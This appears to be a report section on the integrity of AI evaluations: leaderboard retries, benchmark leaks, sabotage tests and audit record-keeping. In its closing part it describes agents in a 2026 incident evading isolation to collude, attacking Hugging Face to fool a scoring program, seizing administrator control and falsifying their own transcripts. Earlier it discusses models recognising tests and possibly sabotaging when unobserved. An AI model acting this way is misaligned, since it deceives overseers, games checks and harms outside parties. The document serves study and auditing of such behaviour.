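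The proctor also has to consider whether the company wants a high or low score. A company advertising a coding model wants a high score, but if the test measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon, the company wants a low one, so the proctor has to watch for too few attempts, too little computing power and clumsy prompts.

### Raising a score without lying

Suppose a coding agent has a 60% chance of completing each of 200 tasks. A single run would score about 60%, but the developer could do better in several ways:

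- **Extra attempts.** If the agent gets two tries at each task and either can count, the expected score rises to 84%.
- **Missing runs.** The software crashes during 10 tasks, and the developer leaves them out as faulty. The agent completed 120 of the other 190, which is 63%.
- **Better prompts.** Staff try several sets of instructions on the test itself and publish the score from the best one.
- **Generous marking.** After reading the answers, staff decide that a program with one small bug is good enough.

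The developer could defend each of these choices and disclose them all in a footnote, but the rival models' scores in the same chart may come from one try and a strict marking scheme.

The people who write a test can also bias it by choosing questions after seeing how some models answer them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong, so a new model of the same ability would score higher than those five.

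Private retries are harder to spot because each run can follow the rules. The developer runs the whole test several times, perhaps on slightly different versions of the agent, and publishes only the best result. With 200 tasks, luck typically moves the agent's score up or down by about 3.5 percentage points, an amount called the standard error. A single run has roughly a 7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors too high. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about half.

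If all the versions are equally good, the best run will on average be too high by this much:

| Private runs | Excess, in standard errors | Published score of the 60% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 68% |

One simple remedy is to run the winning version again, which would, on average, bring its score back to 60%. Publishing all ten runs is even better, because their average would typically be only about one point off. In practice the versions usually differ a little, so the winner's lead is due partly to luck and partly to better performance.

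### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of private retries comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each player's strength from who beat whom. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

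In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests. They found that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once under false names and could publish only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private models and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

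To see how much retries could help, they submitted the same model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing more variants raised the best score, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

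LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depended on the spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this advantage would fade as new votes came in. It also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

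LMArena seems to be right about the size of the effect. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, one standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal models would score about 22 points too high by luck. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would reduce the excess to about 10. Both figures are much less than 100 points, though luck could still move a model up several places.

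LMArena also argued that the identical copies' scores differed only by statistical noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from that noise.

LMArena thinks it is good if private testing of variants that really differ helps companies find the version people like most. That would be reasonable if companies always released the version they had tested, and if the version with the most votes were also the most useful.

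### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta gave Llama 4 Maverick an arena score of 1417 but attributed it to "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one it released. Nothing in the sentence was false, but a reader could easily miss the difference.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. It said Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The ordinary version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's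 plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

The site has since tightened its rules. Under the April 30, 2026 version, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. This in effect retests the winner, which should remove most of the luck. A company that wants a score published shortly before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard and tests it again. Once Arena starts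 testing a public model, the company can't stop the test, even if the model is doing badly.

Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit each company to a few variants at a time, for example three. Arena has done neither. Companies can still withdraw an unreleased model and get its results privately, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a score belongs to a company's only candidate or the best of 27.

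Private testing also gives a company training data, because LMArena shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the arena itself. The size of the benefit on the live site is unclear. Collecting new votes wouldn't remove the benefit, though, because the model would have become better at pleasing arena voters.

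### Which chatbot did the voters see?

Testers and developers can disagree about test conditions even when nobody is cheating. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* described a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and for Anthropic's Claude the figure was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web.

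Anthropic's objection was plausible. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that sends people with questions about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service, and says that every Claude.ai conversation includes instructions on political neutrality. It doesn't mention the developer interface. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reported that Anthropic and Meta had already said they did not build their chatbots' election safeguards into their developer interfaces. CBS News reported that Meta had dismissed an earlier test of election answers as "meaningless" for a similar reason.

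Still, a banner doesn't correct the wrong answer beside it. Testers can reasonably use the developer interface to measure a model's knowledge of voting, but they have to use the website to find out what voters see. The nonprofit's check on the web was a good idea, but its value depends on how many questions it covered. With an error rate of one in three and 100 separate questions on each interface, a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

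De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) acknowledged the same weakness in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, and collected 2,400 answers. A program sent the questions to five models through developer interfaces, but Meta offered no comparable interface, so staff typed the questions into its chatbot. They warned that Meta's results were not directly comparable with the others, that the developer interfaces might lack safeguards, and that they had asked each question only once.

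Their results also show how much the scoring rule matters. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions fell short, but more than half of these were correct and only left out something useful, such as a deadline. Only 12% of all the answers were wrong or outdated. A journalist could fairly report either figure, but the two figures would give very different impressions.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. For conditions like these, the best time to hear from the company is before the test, when nobody knows which conditions will produce the better score and the company has less reason to argue for the convenient ones. A proctor could ask each company which product and settings its customers use, publish the replies, and also run a random sample of the test questions through the website.

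### PeerBench

Wohnig and colleagues propose to test AI models much as states test new lawyers, with secret questions and identical conditions. Their prototype, PeerBench, spreads the work among many people so that no single organisation has to be trusted with the whole exam. It works like this:

1. **Registration.** Question writers, reviewers and developers sign up with credentials such as a university email address. Writers and reviewers put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.
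2. **Commitment.** A writer submits a test and a program to score it. The central server records a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
3. **The test.** The server schedules the test for every registered model. The writer questions each model once, keeps the answers and calculates the scores.
4. **Review.** The server picks at least three reviewers at random. They see small parts of the test as images that they can't copy, check that the scores match the answers, and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
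5. **Weighting.** Better tests from more reputable writers count for more in a model's overall score.
6. **Retirement.** The server regularly retires tests, starting with worthless ones and then the oldest. It publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews, so that anyone can check them against the commitment.

If a test has quality *q* and its writer has reputation *r*, its weight is 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *r*/100), or zero if that comes out negative. A test rated 0 from a writer with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6, almost as much as the 0.7 given to a test rated 1 from a writer with no reputation. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change, and this near-equality seems a good thing to fix first.

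The reviewers' incentives also need to change, because a reviewer who alone notices a serious flaw would do better to keep quiet. Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see each other's ratings of the same test.

The prototype relies on developers and test writers to be honest. The ideal version would run every model inside the same sealed computing environment, but in the prototype, models stay on their developers' servers and answer over the internet. A developer could therefore save the questions or give the model extra help. A writer could also leak a test to a friendly developer beforehand, and the hash commitment wouldn't reveal it. Wohnig and colleagues hope to catch such cheating by comparing scores across writers, and to deter it with penalties. They accept that the questions stay secret only if the writers are honest.

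PeerBench gives each model only one attempt at each test, but a company might still enter several variants and advertise the best.

The fairest comparison would use questions written before any of the models came out, with all the models tested at once and the questions never reused. But this would require a constant supply of good new questions, and developers would have to wait for the next exam. The prototype mostly tests models on request, so two models on the leaderboard may have answered different questions. Wohnig and colleagues also want some sessions in which all the models take the same test.

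Under the proposal, a neutral body such as NIST could host the tests, and modest entry fees and public funds would pay for them. Retired questions would remain available for practice, so researchers would still get the quick feedback that open benchmarks give them.

This kind of exam suits mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check the answers. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would sabotage its owner's work needs a different kind of test.

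### A test run by a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to measure that in tests that its own staff designed and ran. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage the AI safety research it was asked to help with, such as work to make another model less inclined to protect itself.

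The staff found no sabotage, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help. An AI grader flagged some possible sabotage, but every flagged case that staff checked was a false alarm. If the institute had published the grader's output unchecked, it would have wrongly reported sabotage.

The institute faced its own version of the retry problem. A second AI model played the user and the computer system, and could rewind the conversation and try another approach. It often did this when the model being tested refused or said that it suspected a test. One scenario could therefore have several endings, and an evaluator who reported only the last one would miss what happened in the others. Souly and colleagues counted results in three ways: on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over all branches.

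This arrangement requires less trust in the developer than the developer's own testing does, because the institute chose the scenarios, ran them and judged the results. The institute still depended on the companies for some evidence: it could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models, but not of GPT-5. Readers also have to trust that the early version of Opus 4.5 behaved like the one Anthropic later released.

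### When the model recognises the test

A proctor can't stop a model from recognising a test and changing its behaviour. Proctoring may even make this evaluation awareness more likely, because a sealed environment with standard conditions could be easier to recognise. People taking an exam also know they are being tested, which does little harm if the examiner wants to see their best work. But many AI safety tests are meant to show how a model behaves when it thinks no one is watching. A test the model recognises may not show this, just as a driving test can't show whether a candidate speeds when alone.

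Souly and colleagues measured how often two of the models brought up the possibility of a test without anyone asking:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, early version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

These figures probably understate how often the models recognised the test, since a model can notice something without writing it down. When the institute asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage tests from real use, so its lower figures don't show that it was worse at spotting tests.

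A model may treat a task as a test because the environment looks fake. The institute reduced this problem by imitating Claude Code's tools and recreating tasks from its staff's work. On these ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models were better at recognising the sabotage tests, because the request itself can look suspicious no matter how realistic the setting is. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet use models for many of the highest-stakes tasks. They point out that this would be less of a problem if companies later used models for the same tasks, because the model would then suspect a test in real use too and would presumably behave as it had in the simulation.

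An auditor should publish the rate of test awareness alongside the result, and check whether the model behaved differently in the conversations where it mentioned a test. If it behaved worse when it didn't mention one, it may have behaved well in the others only because it thought it was being tested. If there is no difference, the result is more reassuring, but the model may have recognised some tests without saying so. Souly and colleagues concede that their tests could miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

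## Keeping test questions and answers secure

Even if a proctor enforces every rule of a test, the score can be misleading if the model's training data included the answers. This contamination can happen without cheating, because the web text that developers train on often includes published tests.

### Where a question can leak

Suppose a mathematician writes a problem for a private test. It can leak at every stage of its life:

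- **Writing.** The mathematician asks a chatbot whether the problem is hard enough, which sends it to an AI developer.
- **Review.** Other experts check the answer, and each of them now has a copy.
- **Storage.** A hacker could break into the server that holds the questions and answers, or an employee could copy them. A sponsor may have its own copy.
- **Testing.** A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives the question and could keep it. A model that can search the web may also find the answer there.
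- **Scoring.** An AI judge usually needs the correct answer for comparison. If the judge runs on a developer's servers, that developer gets the question and the answer together.
- **Retirement.** The test's owner publishes the question, and later models train on it.

The testing stage is the hardest to secure, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also names it as a weak point of private tests. Epoch AI, a research group, addressed this problem for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, by running it on another company's servers "for data security", according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. That company's service failed so often that Epoch AI scored the model on 100 random problems instead of the full set.

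A closed model rarely allows this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how its staff ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website after OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out. The test included 20 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI. The correct answers stayed with Epoch AI, but the questions passed through OpenAI's servers.

### How much a leak adds

Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of the questions by its own ability, and a share *c* of the questions has leaked. If it remembers every leaked answer, it gets all of *c* right, plus a share *p* of the rest:

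observed score = *c* + *p*(1 − *c*) = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

A model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 60%, when a fifth of the questions have leaked. The same leak would raise a model with 20% accuracy to 36%, but one with 90% accuracy only to 92%. Weak models gain the most, so a leak can easily put a worse model ahead of a better one.

The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others and that the model never forgets an answer. The second assumption is often wrong. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact not given in the task, so an uninformed model could only guess. Singh then trained two versions of each of two models. Each version saw the answers to half the tasks, so Singh could compare results on the same task with and without a leak.

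The leak raised scores from about 25% to between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Perfect memorization would have added 75 points. The size of the gain depends partly on Singh's settings, which applied the extra training at less than half strength, so it is not a general estimate of the effect of leaks. The gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) or restructured them (2.8 to 5.6), so rewording a leaked test does not remove the advantage from the leak.

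### Tests that leaked

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns models into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question from one of 20 tests, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test and their answers, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including a typing error in one of the official solutions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of the set.

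The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last.

This new ranking is not reliable either. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% because it had recited all but six of the problems, and it solved those six. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, ERNIE's published scores imply that it got about 86% of the unrecited questions right, against 91% overall. Either the leak added little to its score, or the researchers' strict matching rule missed many other leaked questions. Counting leaked questions as wrong gives a minimum score, not an estimate of ability. In the example above, it would lower the score from 60% to 40%, and neither figure is accurate.

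The same study found signs of leaks in a finished coding agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 9 of 63 tasks, the agent mentioned rules that the hidden grading program checked but the instructions left out. Its predecessor did so in one task. An AI judge counted these cases, and the agent may have guessed some of the rules. For instance, it knew the permitted vocal ranges in a task about harmonising a tune, but it could have inferred them because choirs have fairly standard ranges.

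In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped because many of the problems were faulty and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole test was faulty. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose problems that one of its models often failed.

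To look for leaks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official solutions and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced code or exact wording from some of the problems. GPT-5 might have given away answers in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI didn't publish how many problems each model could recall, so nobody can use the formula to correct the scores.

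Faulty problems lower scores and leaks raise them, so a score of 80% could be too high or too low, which is a good reason to drop the test. OpenAI also had a competitive motive, since Anthropic's figures from the same month put Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%, though OpenAI's evidence counted against its own model too.

Answers can also reach a model during a test. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after an improved check flagged more answers that the model had obtained in unintended ways.

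### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a test can be secret from the public but not from a developer. Epoch AI launched this set of original, very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that no leading model solved more than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025).

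Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of the benchmark's problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. Those details came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. Most of them had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI acknowledged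 that its contract would have allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in response to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had agreed not to. But the agreement was only verbal, and it wouldn't necessarily stop staff from using the problems to choose between versions of a model, an opportunity OpenAI's rivals didn't have.

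Besiroglu also pointed to a holdout set, a group of questions kept from the developer so that a model's scores on them can be compared with its scores on the rest. But Epoch AI had not finished this set when OpenAI announced the o3 score. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

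Epoch AI made three main changes. It promised to tell contributors and the public from the start about sponsors and their access. It withheld the solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems from OpenAI, though OpenAI still received the questions and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, a later set of 48 even harder private problems, it withheld 20 questions along with their solutions. Withholding the questions as well is a better design, at least until OpenAI receives them in the first test.

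### Why 50 secret questions are too few

Suppose a developer has seen 250 questions and their answers, and the tester has held out another 50. If the model scores much better on the 250, the answers may have leaked into its training. But some gap will usually appear by luck. At about 50% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points.

By convention, a gap counts as more than chance only if it reaches about twice the standard error, a threshold of roughly 15 points here. If a fifth of the 250 answers leaked, the expected gap would be only 10 points, and the comparison would detect the leak about one time in four. Adding more open questions would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 held-out questions. The tester would need to hold out about 160 questions for a 10-point gap to reach the threshold.

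FrontierMath has almost exactly this problem. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. The formula predicts a 10-point gap for a leak of a fifth of the answers, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size too.

On Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the held-out problems, solving 10 of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have and 5 of the 28 that it did. Epoch AI correctly concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting, meaning that the model had not done better on the problems OpenAI could see. But if the two groups were equally hard, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may be easier, and an easier holdout set can hide a leak. Testers could check this by seeing whether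 other developers' models also do better on the held-out problems.

### What the safeguards prove

Keeping questions private prevents only one of the five kinds of contamination that *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes. This is direct contamination, in which the model trains on the test itself, and it is prevented only as long as the questions stay private. In the other four kinds, the model trains on the source used to write the question, learns of an event it is supposed to predict, trains on very similar questions, or finds the answer during the test.

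Even when a test question is kept private, its answer can be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

Each of the common safeguards proves something fairly narrow:

| Safeguard | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | The owner never published the test | That reviewers, sponsors and developers kept it secret |
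| Rotation (replacing questions regularly) | A model that finished training earlier didn't train on the new questions | That the new questions are as hard as the old ones |
| Canary string | A model that repeats the string probably trained on a file containing it | That a model which doesn't repeat it is clean |
| Access log | Which accounts opened the file | What people did with it afterwards |
| Contract | What the developer promised | Whether it kept the promise |
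| Hash commitment | The file has not changed since a certain date | That nobody else saw it |
| Delayed publication | The questions and scoring were sound, or not | Anything until the test is over |

A canary string is a unique piece of text that the owner puts in every test file. Honest developers can search their training data for it and remove the files that contain it. It does little against a dishonest developer, who could delete the string and keep the questions, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) warns. Copies of a question on other websites may not include the string.

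*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has the same canary string in its public files and its private questions. If a model repeats the string, the private questions may have leaked, or the developer may have trained on the public files. The designers would treat the repetition as a leak of the private questions if the developer never had access to the public files, but that lack of access is almost impossible to establish. Using a different canary for each set would make it easier to tell which one the model was trained on.

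PeerBench uses hash commitments, which are published fingerprints of data, to reveal changes to a test. Suppose a tester's answer key is the single character 2. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns it into a 64-character fingerprint that starts with d4735e3a. The tester publishes the fingerprint before the test and the key afterwards, and anyone can run the function on the key to check that they match. If the tester had changed the key to 3 in the meantime, the fingerprint would start with 4e074085.

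This key is too short to stay secret, because a developer could hash every digit from 0 to 9 and see which one matches. The tester should therefore add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveal the number along with the key.

A tester could cheat by publishing fingerprints of ten answer keys and later revealing only the most convenient one, so each test needs a single official fingerprint. Hashing each question separately lets the tester reveal a few for checking while keeping the rest secret. When the tester corrects an error, a new fingerprint would show readers that the test has changed.

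The most useful combination for an audit is probably new questions, a written contract covering every use of them, and a hash commitment. The auditor should also record what the model looked up during each run, because the test's author can't guarantee that the model won't find the answers. Angulo and colleagues found that none of 41 model reports and evaluation papers addressed all five kinds of contamination, though the people who classified the documents often disagreed.

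### The case against secret tests

When test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for sealed exams but acknowledges that closed tests also make it harder to tell why a score has changed.

FrontierMath is an example of the problem. In 2024, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, and Epoch AI offered bounties to people who found more. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. For more than a year, people had compared models on a test with many faulty problems, and the public could read only 12 of the test's problems.

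Such errors matter more as models improve. When the best model scored 2%, a wrong answer in the key rarely affected anyone. A model that can solve most of the problems loses a point for each correct answer that the key marks as wrong. (Wrong keys do have one use, because a model that gives the same strange wrong answer may have seen the key.)

Publishing a test lets outsiders look for errors, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. SWE-bench Verified was public, and three experts had reviewed each problem, but OpenAI took a year and a half to report how many of the problems were faulty.

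Test designers have tried several compromises. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes options between fully public and fully closed access, such as publishing questions without answers or sharing them only with researchers. The FACTS Grounding test publishes half its questions so that outsiders can inspect them and compare a model's scores on the two halves. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, keeps all its live questions private but publishes its methods, results and 10 to 20 unused grammar questions per language. Readers can judge the style of the questions but can't check whether a particular answer in the real test is wrong.

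A small panel of outside experts could check the questions for errors under a confidentiality agreement. They should see every question and have no ties to the sponsor, and the tester should publish the error rate they find. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but showing the questions to a few careful mathematicians is much less risky than sending them to every developer whose model takes the test. AI can also help with the checking, as it did for FrontierMath, preferably on servers that no developer controls.

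Some tests avoid the conflict by having no answer key to steal, so anyone can read the questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI also has a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. To solve one, a model has to write a proof that a computer can verify. But once someone publishes a solution, that problem is no longer a fair test for later models, and few of the safety questions auditors care about have answers a computer can check.

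## Keeping the records of a test intact and proving which model was tested

Keeping the questions secret protects a test until the model answers them. After that, the evidence is a set of files, which are easy to copy, edit or lose. An auditor who reads them months later needs to know that they are complete, unaltered and from the model the company sells. Criminal courts have long dealt with a similar problem.

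### Chain of custody

Suppose the police take a blood sample from a driver they suspect of drinking. The sample goes through four steps:

1. **Identify.** A nurse writes the driver's name, the date and a unique number on the tube.
2. **Seal.** The nurse closes the tube with tape that tears if anyone opens it.
3. **Log each transfer.** Everyone who takes the tube signs for it and notes the time.
4. **Verify.** The laboratory checks the number, the tape and the signatures before it tests the blood.

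If the custody log for a driver's blood sample has a gap, the driver's lawyer can argue that someone swapped the tube. A complete log shows that the laboratory tested the right blood, but not that its equipment was accurate.

Computer files need a different kind of seal, because someone can change a file without leaving a visible mark. Investigators who seize a computer usually copy its disk and calculate a hash of the copy, so that any later change will show. An auditor could use hash commitments in the same way for the records of an AI test:

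| Record | What to seal | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights and any filters around the model | Someone replaced the model partway through the test |
| Settings | Standing instructions, tools, safeguards and computing budget | Staff changed a setting between runs |
| Transcripts | Everything the model read, wrote and did | Someone edited an embarrassing passage |
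| Timestamps | The time of each action, from a clock the developer doesn't control | Staff wrote the marking scheme after reading the answers |
| Scores | Each score and the program that produced it | Staff marked some answers again |

The tester should also number the runs before they start. Perfect seals on 98 transcripts don't reveal that there were 100 runs.

### The Hugging Face investigation

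In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

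OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. The results are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes the terms:

- **People.** Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research.
- **Time.** They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was for two days.
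- **Questions.** They could answer seven. These covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.
- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13.
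- **Publication.** The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.
- **Money.** They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

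### Problems with the evidence

OpenAI assembled all the datasets. The investigators could ask for more, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those, though OpenAI later found six. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

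For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace another 100 random messages and found a likely writer for 99. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, the investigators would have had about a 4% chance of doing this well, so they probably had transcripts from nearly all the agents that mattered. But most of the transcripts had small gaps and some stopped early, and the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

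This check can find missing transcripts but not missing messages, because the 100 messages came from a copy of the board that OpenAI also supplied. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained administrator control over the system that stored the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, but they couldn't rule it out.

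The agents had also altered some of the records, and over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, half of their estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also gave them the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes of those.

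About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't query, so the investigators couldn't recreate the situation to see whether the model would behave the same way. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off its own researchers' access too. This may preserve the model as evidence, but a later investigator would need a hash made at the time and kept outside OpenAI to be sure it was still the same model.

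The investigators also had too much to read themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it was lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it were. A model from another developer would have been a better choice. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open model on its own servers.

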